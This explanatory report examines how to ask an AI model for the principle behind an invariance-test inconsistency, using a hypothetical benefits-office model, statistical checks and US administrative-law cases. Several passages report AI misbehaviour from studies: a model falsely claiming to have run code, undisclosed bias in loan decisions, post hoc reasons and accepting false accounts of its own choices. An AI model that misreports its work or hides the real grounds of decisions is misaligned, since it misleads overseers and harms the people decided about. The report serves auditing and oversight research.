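# Requiring AI systems to state the distinction behind an apparent inconsistency

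## Why a model is asked to explain a difference between two cases

An invariance test checks whether a model's decision about a case stays the same when the tester changes one feature that ought to make no difference. If the decision changes, the original and altered cases form a flagged pair. Such tests are useful where nobody knows for certain what the correct decision is, because they only compare the model's decisions with one another.

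A flagged pair can mean that the model made a mistake, or that the designers listed a feature as irrelevant when it matters or goes together with something that matters. One proposal for telling these apart is to require the model to state the general distinction that explains why it treated the two cases differently. This statement, called the model's articulation, is faithful if it matches how the model decides, including in cases it has not yet seen.

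In a hypothetical case, a benefits office uses a model to review applications that missed the deadline and recommend whether to excuse the delay. Applicants have 14 days from the date printed on the office's notice. The designers listed postcode as irrelevant. A tester takes the file of a town applicant who applied five days late and changes only the postcode, to that of a remote village. The model recommends excusing the delay for the village applicant but not for the town applicant, and across many such pairs it favours rural applicants more often. When the office asks for the principle behind the difference, the model answers that it recommends excusing lateness when the official notice arrived too late to act on.

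The files do not record when the notice arrived. If the answer is true, the model has been using postcode as a proxy for slow post, which means postcode matters only because the two tend to go together. The answer may instead be a post hoc reason, one given after the decision that played no part in it. The office cannot tell from the wording which of these is the case.

### Consistency checks without an answer key

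Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, set out the formal scheme behind tests of this kind. They had in mind models that outperform people, whose single decisions no human can reliably mark right or wrong. People can still verify some relations between decisions. Let f be the model and x₁, x₂, … its inputs. Let P be a relation that people can check on the inputs, and Q a relation that people can check on the outputs. The tester picks P and Q so that whenever P holds of the inputs, Q must hold of the true answers. The model is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for all inputs,

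P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

A single counterexample proves that at least one of the outputs is wrong, though not which one. In the simplest case, invariance, P means that the inputs are close and Q means that the outputs are close. In the benefits office, P is true of two files that differ only in postcode, and Q is true of two recommendations that agree.

The scheme also covers rules about order and arithmetic. Forecasts of the men's 100-metre record must not rise from one year to the next, and the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to one. Fluri and colleagues tried such rules on chess engines, forecasts and legal judgments. Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any human player, rates a position between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. Swapping the two players' positions makes no real difference to the game, but it changed the engine's rating by more than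 0.05 in 0.4% of 400,000 positions. Failures were rare, but rotating or mirroring a board changed the estimated chance of winning by up to 69%. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, gave probabilities more than 0.2 apart for rewordings of the same forecasting question in 12.5% of cases. Chance variation in the model's output accounted for less than a fifth of these gaps.

Their bail experiment is the closest to the benefits office case. They wrote ten altered versions of each of 1,560 real suspects, keeping the demographic data the same but making the criminal record plainly better or plainly worse. They then asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, whether to grant bail. Even with randomness set to its minimum, the model denied bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record in 78 of the 1,560 cases, or 5%. The experiment tests order, since a worse record must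 never help, but it follows the same logic as an invariance test. In a separate experiment on human rights cases, they paraphrased the fact to which a smaller legal model gave most weight, and half of that model's findings of "no violation" flipped.

The bail figure is out of date. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to decide which state's law governed a claim over a car accident, a case that an earlier study had given to 61 US federal judges. Versions of the case varied the applicable doctrine, the place of the accident and which party was more sympathetic. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in every case, against 52% for the judges. Making one party more sympathetic did not change its decisions, so it passed an invariance test for sympathy. Crude failures like those found in 2023 are therefore a poor guide to what a tester will find in a current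 model. A larger share of the remaining flagged pairs will probably involve features whose relevance is debatable.

### When the rule itself is open to doubt

Fluri and colleagues mainly used what they call hard rules, which hold without exception. They acknowledge that every violation of such a rule is a real bug, but that testers find fewer bugs this way. Looser rules would catch more possible bugs, but a human or a trustworthy model would have to check each one. The researchers expected looser rules to become necessary as models improve and obvious errors become rarer. Even their paraphrase tests, which they checked by hand, may have included rewordings that a reader could reasonably take to describe a different event.

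The postcode rule is one of the looser ones. Breaking a rule proves that one of two outputs is wrong only if the correct answers follow that rule. The rules of chess guarantee this for a mirrored position, but the postcode rule rests on the designers' opinion of what matters in a late application, which they formed before they had seen many of the cases. A pair flagged under the postcode rule therefore means that either the model or the designers' list is wrong, and the test can't determine which.

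The same doubt applies to the human judges' results in the GPT-5 comparison. Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error, because the original study did. They add that some of the judges were applying a standard, which is a flexible test, and may have been using the discretion it allows. Legal realists, who hold that judges often depart from formal rules for moral and policy reasons, would go further and call some of these departures proper. On that view, the scoring behind the judges' 52% counted justified departures as errors along with real mistakes.

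A paper by Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities, published in *Nature* in February 2026, gives another reason to examine the reasoning behind a model's decision. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, describes the paper as separating moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. To test for competence, the team would vary many features of each scenario, some morally relevant and some not. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable when it protects a surprise party, so a competent model's judgment should change when the party is added but not when the day of the week changes.

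The distinction between performance and competence explains why an office should care about the grounds for a recommendation even when the recommendation looks right. A model that excuses the correct applicants because they live in villages will make mistakes as soon as the post speeds up. But to test competence, somebody must first sort features into relevant and irrelevant. This is harder for postcodes than for weekdays, and the team warns that moral norms vary between domains and cultures, so the sorting remains open to challenge.

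### What an explanation must answer, and when it is due

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, asked what people want when they demand an explanation from a decision-maker. They were a working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists. By an explanation they mean a description, in terms a human can follow, of how a decision-maker went from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. To be of use it has to answer at least one of these questions:

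- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or different-looking cases the same one?

An invariance test has already answered the question about changing a factor by showing that changing the postcode changed the result. A list of main factors would add little, since it might include postcode without showing how it affected the result. The office still lacks a comparison of the two cases. Doshi-Velez and colleagues illustrate the value of such a comparison with a bank that takes income into account. Income is a proper ground for refusing a loan, but a bank that weighs it heavily for one applicant and lightly for a similar one becomes unpredictable, and customers have reason to distrust it.

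Explanations take time and effort, so the group also asked when society treats a decision-maker as obliged to give one. They found three conditions. First, the decision must affect somebody else. An investor may have to explain losing a client's money, but not losing their own. Second, knowing whether the decision was wrong must be useful, usually because somebody can compensate the harm or decide better next time. Third, somebody must have reason to think that the process has gone wrong or is about to. They may suspect the inputs, for example because one is a proxy for forbidden information, or distrust a decision-maker who has something to gain. The outcome itself can also give them a reason, and the group's leading example is a decision-maker who decides differently for two apparently identical subjects.

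That example is a flagged pair, and the benefits office also meets the other conditions because the refused applicant loses money and the office can reopen the file. Doshi-Velez and colleagues treat the conditions as matters of degree, so strong suspicion can justify demanding an explanation even when the harm is small. They find the same pattern in American civil suits, where a plaintiff's evidence of error forces the defendant to give an innocent explanation or concede. Agencies that treat like cases differently face a similar demand under administrative law.

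The group also recorded the objection that people are notoriously inaccurate when they give reasons after the event, so an explanation can hide more than it reveals. For a language model, this objection matters more than the one about cost, because a model can write a paragraph of reasons in seconds and nearly all the work is in checking whether they are true.

Logicians have given the comparison question an exact form. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, start from two sets of facts, S and S′, and two properties, φ and ψ. S has φ and lacks ψ, and S′ has ψ and lacks φ. The answer consists of three formulas: θ for what is special about S, θ′ for what is special about S′, and χ for the context they share. They must satisfy

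S ⊨ θ ∧ χ ⊨ φ ∧ ¬ψ  and  S′ ⊨ θ′ ∧ χ ⊨ ¬φ ∧ ψ

where ⊨ means "entails". The three formulas together must be as short as possible, and among equally short answers the one with the longest χ wins. This pushes everything the cases have in common into the context. In an explanation of why one animal is a cat and another a dog, "cannot fly" belongs in χ if it belongs anywhere.

In the benefits office case, let φ be "excused" and ψ "refused". The definition rules out the explanation we would like, in which θ is "the notice arrived too late to act on" and θ′ is "the notice arrived in time", because S must entail θ and the file contains no delivery date. Since the two files differ only in postcode, θ and θ′ have to mention postcode, so the formal answer just repeats the feature that the tester changed. An articulation has to go beyond the files and name the consideration that makes the feature matter,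 in terms general enough to apply to other applicants.

### Ways of putting the question to a model

The nearest published proposal is *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, a 2026 position paper by Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues. They distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that inconsistency is sometimes justified under each. They think consistency should be a norm that a model may depart from when recognisable moral or contextual reasons justify the departure and those reasons are transparent. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) offers a legal analogy for why the reasons should be general. When several rules fit the precedents equally well, a judge chooses between them on grounds such as justice or policy and then gives reasons, which later decision-makers use in their own cases.

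Experimenters have worded the question in several ways, and neither a norm nor an analogy determines which to use. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one model investigates another's odd behaviour by editing its prompts. In one investigation, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error rate fell to 1 in 30. The team derives two kinds of follow-up question from such findings. An open question, such as why the model gave the wrong range, can reveal a cause that nobody had considered, which is what the benefits office needs. If the model is instead asked a closed question, such as whether renaming the parameters would change its answer, it replies yes or no, and anyone can check the reply by making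 the edit.

Other studies have models make comparisons. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026), models choose a candidate and then explain why they passed over a rival, typically by naming a concrete fact that the rival's profile lacks. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) takes its form of comparison from legal argument and prompts a model to list every distinction between a current case and a precedent. A distinction is either a factor that favoured the precedent's winner and is missing from the current case, or a factor that favours the precedent's loser and appears only in the current case. The definition is precise, but it covers only factors that somebody has already listed, which did not include late delivery of the notice.

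A second model can also ask the questions. In *LM vs LM* (2023), an examiner model questions an examinee over several turns to find inconsistencies that reveal a false factual claim. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) applies the method to explanations, using follow-up questions meant to reveal a contradiction between a model's answer and its previous behaviour. Such an examiner could ask the benefits model what it would do with a town applicant whose notice came late, and compare the reply with the stated principle.

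A model may explain itself poorly no matter who asks. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a model that falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user followed up. The researchers trained a separate observer role inside the same model to answer questions about the assistant, and rewarded it only for accuracy. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the observer scored 0.907 at detecting misconduct such as lying and gaming tests, compared with 0.776 for direct follow-up questions to the assistant. Those questions concern whether a known kind of misbehaviour took place. Asking for an unknown principle is harder, and faithfulness tests are needed because a fluent reply is little evidence that the explanation is accurate.

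There is no standard protocol for asking a model what principle distinguishes the two cases in a flagged pair. Researchers have not settled whether the model should see both cases at once, whether the assistant or a separate observer should answer, or how general the answer must be.

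## Confirming the difference and putting the question to the model

The benefits office has to check that there is a difference to explain before it asks the model for a principle. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can reach different decisions on the same file. If the office mistakes a random difference for a policy, it will ask the model to state a principle that was never applied, and the model may well make one up.

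Suppose the office takes 200 late applications and gives each to the model twice, once with a rural postcode and once with an urban one. The model grants 124 of the rural versions and 82 of the urban ones, where "grants" means that it recommends excusing the delay. The pairs divide as follows:

| | Urban version granted | Urban version refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural version granted | 74 | 50 | 124 |
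| Rural version refused | 8 | 68 | 76 |
| Total | 82 | 118 | 200 |

The model decided 58 of the 200 pairs differently (29%). The office then reruns 200 files unchanged, and 12 verdicts change (6%).

### Rerunning identical cases

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model reaches different decisions on an unchanged case, a rate called the instability floor. The study ran a clinical agent, a model that works through a patient's case in several steps, ten times on each of 16 invented cases. Two runs of the same case led to different decisions in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no criteria. An office that has a model judge excuses for lateness should likewise expect a high floor if it never defines a good excuse.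 Across six models the floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its maker predicted it.

The floor also depends on the settings. Setting the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero removed all disagreement between runs in three of the four models the team ran on its own machines. A model the team accessed through a provider still gave different verdicts across runs at zero. Taking the majority verdict of five runs lowered the main model's floor by 39%. The office therefore has to measure the floor with the settings it uses for real applications.

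Bellibatlu and colleagues also worked out how noise and a real effect combine. Suppose the model grants one version of a file with probability p and the other with probability q. Two runs of the first version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so a model that grants a file nine times out of ten contradicts itself in 18% of reruns. If the tester runs each version once, the probability that the verdicts differ is

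½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

Half the part in square brackets is the average floor of the two versions, and the postcode adds (p − q)². Because the difference is squared, a shift of 0.1 in the probability adds only one percentage point to the share of differing verdicts. A share close to the floor therefore doesn't prove that the postcode has no effect.

Some auditors already include these controls. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) compares the two versions of each case using the same random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. It reports the noise floor beside every estimate, along with the smallest effect the audit could have detected.

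### Testing the direction of the gap

Noise changes verdicts in both directions equally often, whereas a real preference for rural applicants changes them mostly in one. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses this difference. It ignores the 142 pairs on which the verdicts agree and asks whether the other 58 split more unevenly than coin tosses would:

z = (50 − 8) / √(50 + 8) = 42 / 7.62 ≈ 5.5

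The result is in standard deviations, and researchers usually treat anything above 1.96 as significant. An exact calculation gives a chance of about one in 60 million for a split at least this uneven, so noise does not explain the gap. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend this test when the tester has run each version only once and the cases are independent. If the 200 files were really 20 files with small changes, the evidence would be much weaker. The test can also miss an effect that favours villages in some files and towns in others, because the opposite differences cancel out.

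If noise is equally common in both versions, the 6% floor accounts for about 12 of the 58 flagged pairs, six of the 50 that favour the rural applicant and six of the eight that favour the urban one. That leaves about 44 real differences in favour of the rural applicant and two in favour of the urban one. A single run of each version cannot show which differences are real. The office should run both versions of each flagged pair, say, ten times, and ask the model only about pairs whose verdicts consistently differ.

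### Changing the words but not the meaning

McNemar's test shows that the edit pushes verdicts in one direction, but the model may be reacting to the edit's wording rather than to where the applicant lives. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?* that every edit to a text changes its wording along with its meaning. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. It changed its answer almost as often, in 14.1%, when they reworded one sentence and left the gender alone. Without the second experiment, the first would have looked like evidence that the model is sensitive to gender.

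Their remedy is to compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. They applied it to an earlier study that reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, about as many as chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. The method still detected a small gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies, so it does not erase every effect. Sensitivity to wording is also widespread. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models that grade other models' work and found that rewording the request reduced agreement on all four tasks.

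The benefits office can run a similar control by replacing one urban postcode with another. It can also repeat the test with several villages, or give the village's name instead of its postcode. If the gap appears with only one rural postcode, the model is probably reacting to that string of characters, and there may be no general principle to ask for.

### How easily moral verdicts change

Whether to excuse a late application is partly a moral question, and several teams have tested how stable models' answers to such questions are. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 60 pleasant, neutral or unpleasant short stories and pictures, featuring things such as a picnic or a foul smell. They put the stories before unrelated moral questions and measured how the probability of each answer changed. In some experiments, the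 probability shifted by 30 percentage points or more. On a set of everyday situations, unpleasant stories made Google's Gemma-3-4B 48 percentage points more likely to call an action wrong.

The neutral stories show how much of this came from mood. Mood did matter for Gemma, since an unpleasant story raised its disapproval even more when compared with a neutral story than when compared with no story. Most of the drop for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, came from adding a story of any kind, which is the problem that Yang and colleagues describe. On questions with a clearly right answer, unpleasant stories made Llama 30 points less likely to choose that answer, but no model in that experiment did more than 9 points worse with an unpleasant story than with a neutral one.

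Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it increased the effect for two of them. The shifts were smaller for GPT-4.1 than for the other models tested, all of which were very small models, so the 30-point figure is a poor guide to what an office would see from a current large model. Shaw and colleagues also concede that moral irrelevance is subjective. When one model reasoned aloud about a story involving an untidy roommate, it suggested that the experience might have put the person in a bad mood and so affected their decision. This connection is weak, but a tester who asked for a principle might well get it as an answer.

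van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They collected 129,156 judgments of altered versions from four models. Small edits, such as changing the weather, reversed or altered 7.5% of verdicts. This was within the noise, since the models disagreed with themselves in 4% to 13% of unchanged cases. Retelling the same conflict from another point of view changed 24.3%.

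They also ran a sample of the unchanged conflicts 15 times each. A model's verdict was most likely to flip after an edit if it already varied across these runs. About half of the verdicts that blamed nobody changed, compared with 8.9% of those that blamed the other party. For the benefits office, borderline files produce the most noise, but they are also where a real consideration of modest weight would tip the decision. Discarding them would remove some of the pairs most likely to reveal a distinction that the designers missed, so it is better to run them more often.

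A model may also fail to apply a principle it has been told to follow. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three open models to reason within one ethical school at a time: duty-based ethics, utilitarianism or virtue ethics. They asked three variants of the question for each scenario and school. They then translated the replies into modal logic, a notation for what must, may or must not happen, and checked each pair of replies for contradictions. The replies contradicted each other in up to 78% of pairs, depending on the scenario and school.

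The models were small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The variants also raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the contradictions may reflect reasonable distinctions. Even so, the result gives reason to be wary of broad answers. If the benefits model replied that it follows a duty of fairness, the office would learn little about how it will handle the next file.

### Influences that the model does not mention

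Many models write out their reasoning before they decide, and the office should read that reasoning before it asks the model anything. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic search for features that affect a model's decisions but do not appear among its stated reasons. A language model reads a few sample files and suggests features that might matter. The system then writes two versions of each file, one with the feature and one without, and applies McNemar's test to the pairs that the tested model decides differently. It reports a feature if the effect is statistically significant and the tested model cites the feature as a reason in no more than 30% of those pairs.

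The search covered seven models and three tasks: hiring, loans and university admissions. It found that gender, race and religion affected decisions without being mentioned, as did less obvious features such as fluency in Spanish and a formal writing style. Most of these effects changed the acceptance rate by between 2 and 6 percentage points. In one example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 received two loan applications with the same finances but a different sentence about religion. It rejected one applicant, citing a high ratio of debt to income, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio. It did not cite religion in either case. Across 2,500 applications, its approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for applicants from minority religions.

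To check the method, the team secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain features. The search found 85% of these hidden biases and correctly set aside every bias that the model stated openly. The method has two limits that matter for the benefits office. It can only find features that a person or model suggests, and an unmentioned feature may still be legitimate, as Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge.

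The office can use the same method on its 58 flagged pairs by counting how often the model's reasoning cites the postcode or slow post. If slow post comes up often, the office already has a principle to test. If it never comes up, the office has more reason to suspect that the model made up its later answer about late notices after the fact. An office that tests many features should also apply a stricter threshold to each, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, because about one in 20 features with no effect will look significant at the 5% level. The postcode result remains significant after this correction.

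### Asking before or after the decision

The office can ask the model for the principle before or after it decides. Asking first is attractive because a reason written before the decision could have influenced it, but the request itself can change the decision.

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, had three open models answer survey questions about affordable housing in the role of US residents. Each model answered with a choice only, with a choice followed by an explanation, and with an explanation followed by a choice. The table shows how often each format with an explanation led to a different answer from the choice alone. Each figure is based on 360 comparisons.

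| Model | Explanation after the choice | Explanation before the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

The middle column gives a rough estimate of the noise, because there the model explains only after choosing. Compared with that, explaining first had a large effect on Gemma and Qwen but a much smaller one on Phi. The direction of the changes also fits this pattern. Gemma and Qwen became less supportive of the housing on average, while Phi's changes nearly cancelled out, as noise would.

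van Nuenen and Sachdeva found something similar in their Reddit conflicts. When the models had to explain before giving a verdict, 22.8% of verdicts differed from those they gave when the verdict came first, and more of them spread the blame or blamed nobody. The figure probably overstates the effect on ordinary cases, because this part of the study deliberately included as many unstable kinds of verdict as stable ones.

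Models that reason at length before answering may be less affected, at least on some tasks. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models choices between gambles and asked for either no explanation, one sentence of explanation or a short mathematical argument. Conversational models' choices shifted with the request, while those of more than half of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, stayed stable. The experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles and did not distinguish explaining before choosing from explaining afterwards.

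A model can also calculate which gamble has the higher expected payoff. The Reddit conflicts have no answer that can be calculated, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that four reasoning models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts on them when the format of the question changed. Deciding whether to excuse a late application is more like judging the Reddit conflicts than choosing between gambles.

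If the benefits model normally decides without writing reasons, asking it for a reason first produces a new decision by a different procedure. The reason may be true of that decision but have nothing to do with the one in the file. Asking afterwards leaves the decision unchanged but risks a post hoc reason, which is also why courts distrust late reasons for administrative decisions.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows that a model's later report of a choice can be misleading. The experimenters told a model to secretly choose one of ten numbered options. The text up to that point was identical in every run, so the model was in the same state each time and no run held a choice of its own. If the model later named an option, it would seem to be reporting an earlier choice but would be making a new one. Similarly, a principle that the benefits model states afterwards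 can be one it formed only when asked.

Asking afterwards is the better default for the office because the question at least concerns the right decision. The office should save the verdict and any written reasoning before it asks. It can also run the 200 pairs again, asking for the reason before the verdict. If the gap between rural and urban applicants then disappears, the office will know that changing the procedure removes it, even if it never learns the cause.

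### In the same session or a fresh one

A model has no memory of a decision beyond the text in front of it. If the office asks in the same session, the model can see its decision and tends to stand by it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this tendency in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked a small Google model for the latitudes of cities, gave it advice supposedly from a second model and let it answer again. It changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. The tendency to keep the first answer largely disappeared when the researchers presented that answer as another model's. The models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them.

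In a fresh session, the model has no earlier verdict to defend, but it also has no record of what it decided. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested what happens when someone misinforms a model about its own choice. Fifteen models each picked the better of two chatbot replies, then were calmly asked why they had preferred the other one. Nine models almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false account in 4% to 33% of cases. When the first turn contained the choice without any reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Models were also more likely to accept the false account when their original preference was weak, as it is in a borderline file.

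The model decided the two files in a flagged pair in separate sessions, so the session that granted the rural application never contained the urban one. Any question about both must therefore include at least one decision from outside the session in which it is asked. The simplest method is to open a new session, show the model both files with their verdicts, and describe these as the verdicts of an earlier review. The office can do this many times and compare the answers.

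Wu's experiment also suggests that the office can check the model's explanation by swapping the verdicts in some sessions, so that the urban applicant appears to have succeeded and the rural one to have failed. If the model gives an equally good principle for the reversed result, its explanation of the real one deserves little trust.

### About one case or about the contrast

The question "Why did you excuse this applicant?" doesn't specify what to compare the decision with. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, recall that the bank robber Willie Sutton, when asked why he robbed banks, said that was where the money was. He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anyone. In their experiment, people and models read 15 short scenes and picked the comparison they thought the questioner had in mind. GPT-5.2 agreed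 with the most common human choice in 10 scenes, and an older Llama model did in 12. So a tester who doesn't state the comparison will sometimes get an answer to a different question.

In the benefits office, the model could truthfully say that it excused the rural applicant because five days is a short delay, but the urban applicant was also five days late. The explanations for the loan decisions that Arcuschin and colleagues describe have the same weakness, since each sounds adequate until somebody compares the two. Naming both files and both verdicts in the question rules out any reason that applies equally to both.

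But two files that differ only in postcode make the purpose of the test obvious. The model may then avoid mentioning the postcode because the topic is sensitive, or give a respectable reason for using it. The office can reduce this risk by asking about the rural file alone in some sessions and about the contrast in others. A principle the model states in both kinds of session is more worth testing than one it states only when shown both files.

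### With permission to admit an error

In some flagged pairs, no principle explains the difference. If the question demands one, the model cannot answer correctly, so the office should allow it to answer "this was an error" or "I cannot say". Offering either option affects the replies, and the office has to take that into account.

Models say they cannot answer more often than they should. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models declined to answer certain questions when "Unknown" was among the options. Without that option, they answered the same questions with about 66% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked why they had declined, they attributed this to the question in at least 94.6% of cases. If the benefits model says that it cannot explain a pair, the office should ask again without allowing that response and treat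 any answer as a guess to test.

Admissions of error are just as hard to interpret, because models give way easily. In Wu's study, most models that had corrected a false account of their choice abandoned that same choice when Wu openly pressed them, with a median rate of 91.4%. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to identify which of several texts a teenager had written, then were told the answer and asked to explain their reasoning. They blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. The paper treats their self-critical explanations as plausible writing rather than a record of how they had judged. The office should therefore offer "this was an error" as a possible answer without hinting that it expects it.

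The office can find out how the model uses these options by including pairs whose explanation the office already knows. Some pairs can be two runs of one unchanged file that happened to come out differently, so no principle explains the difference. In others, the office can add a hospital letter to one file, which plainly gives a good reason for the difference. If the model reports an error in both kinds of pair, it is only being agreeable. If it offers a principle in both, it is inventing some of them.

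The office could ask the benefits model: "An earlier review excused the delay in file A but not in file B. State the general principle, if there is one, that explains the difference and would apply to other applicants. If the difference was an error, or you cannot tell, say so." It should ask this in perhaps 20 fresh sessions, because the model's explanations, like its verdicts, vary from run to run. If 17 of the 20 answers mention a notice that arrived too late, the office has a candidate principle whose faithfulness it can test on further files. If the answers give a dozen different principles, it has no single principle to test yet.

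## What administrative law demands when like cases are treated differently

In many countries, if benefits officials had decided the two cases themselves, the refused applicant could ask a court to make them explain the difference. American judges have developed this duty in the most detail, in disputes over licences, prices and permits. They have had to decide what counts as an explanation and when it comes too late.

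### The quiz-show licences

Before 1960, Daniel Enright and Jack Barry produced television quiz shows in which some contestants secretly received help. The two men also owned Melody Music, which held the licence for WGMA, a radio station in Hollywood, Florida. When the licence came up for renewal, a hearing examiner at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, said their conduct deserved censure but recommended renewing it. The examiner noted that the station had given outstanding service, that the men had broken no law or stated policy of the time, and that the networks shared responsibility for what they broadcast.

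In April 1964 the Commission overruled the examiner. It held that such prolonged deception of viewers was enough reason by itself to refuse renewal. It also found that Enright and Barry had tried to frustrate investigations by a grand jury and network officials.

NBC had carried the shows and for a time owned them, and its licences were up for renewal too. The examiner in that case found that NBC had ignored the evidence of rigging for as long as it ran no risk of exposure. This was a substantial discredit, but the examiner thought the network's broadcasting record outweighed it. Melody Music asked the Commission to hear the two cases together. On 24 July 1964 the Commission refused, saying this would serve no useful purpose. Six days later it renewed several NBC licences without mentioning the quiz shows.

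Melody Music appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Bazelon (1965), in *Melody Music, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, held for the court that the Commission should at least have explained why it treated the station and the network differently. He did not say that either result was wrong. The court sent the decision back to the Commission for better reasons or a new decision. It added that the Commission had to explain how any factual differences related to the purposes of the Communications Act, the statute under which it grants licences, and not merely list them.

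The Commission could easily have listed how Enright and Barry differed from NBC. They made the shows while NBC broadcast them, and the Commission had found that the two men obstructed inquiries. But a list would not explain why a statute meant to serve the public interest should treat the makers of a fraud more harshly than a network that ignored it. Similarly, if the benefits office says only "this applicant lives in a village," it names a difference without explaining why it matters. "The notice arrived too late to act on" connects the difference to the deadline's purpose of giving people a fair amount of time to apply.

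Bazelon also compared the case with those of General Electric and Westinghouse, which had kept their broadcasting licences despite criminal violations of competition law. The Commission thought misconduct in broadcasting was obviously different, but Bazelon thought the difference was not obvious enough to leave unexplained. Judge Fahy agreed with him about NBC but considered the competition cases so unrelated that the Commission did not need to explain the different treatment. The judges disagreed about the choice of comparator, which is a similar case, decided differently, that a court uses to check a stated reason. An invariance test avoids most of this disagreement because the tester creates the comparator by changing a single feature.

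### How later courts applied the rule

Ten years later the D.C. Circuit applied the rule to the FCC again. WEUP, a black-owned radio station in Huntsville, Alabama, wanted to broadcast at night. FCC rules required its signal to cover the city, but annexations had expanded Huntsville's area nearly 25-fold. The night signal would reach 73.4% of the residents and 49% of the area, and the Commission's Review Board refused to waive the coverage requirement. In two earlier cases the Commission had made allowances for sprawling city limits. In one, an Albuquerque station covered only 67.8% of the city's area, and much of the rest was empty.

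The Board mentioned neither case, so the Commission's lawyers tried to distinguish them in court. They had a possible ground, since the Albuquerque station reached 90.6% of the residents. Robinson (1975), in *Garrett v. Federal Communications Commission*, still sent the case back because the Commission itself had to give the explanation, not its lawyers or the judges.

The case most like a flagged pair came from another federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit. Two trucking companies applied to carry iron and steel out of the same two Virginia towns, and the Interstate Commerce Commission decided both applications in one order. It refused to let Contractors Transport serve Maryland, West Virginia and the District of Columbia because a third company, George, already served them adequately. It then let the other applicant, Russell, serve points in all three without mentioning George. George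 had objected only to Contractors' application, which may explain the difference. But the Commission did not say so in its order, and *Contractors Transport Corporation v. United States* (Butzner, 1976) held that a court has no power to supply the missing explanation.

An agency can also state a principle that doesn't explain why it treated two cases differently. *United States Postal Service v. Postal Regulatory Commission* (Edwards, 2015) reviewed a decision about the cap on postal prices. The Postal Service had required customers to use a more demanding barcode to keep a discount. The regulator counted this as a price rise because customers had to alter "a basic characteristic of a mailing". In the same order, it held that a new rule on how customers must bundle certain flat items did not change a basic characteristic, although some customers would pay more under that rule too.

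The court could not see how the phrase separated barcodes from bundles. The regulator had called one change bigger than the other without explaining why size mattered. In court it argued that nearly all customers would comply with a trivial change, so few would end up paying more. The judges refused to consider this argument because it was not in the order, and said it also conflicted with the regulator's own rule against relying on forecasts of customers' behaviour. If the benefits model replied that it excuses lateness in "exceptional circumstances", that phrase would also fail to show the office how the cases differ.

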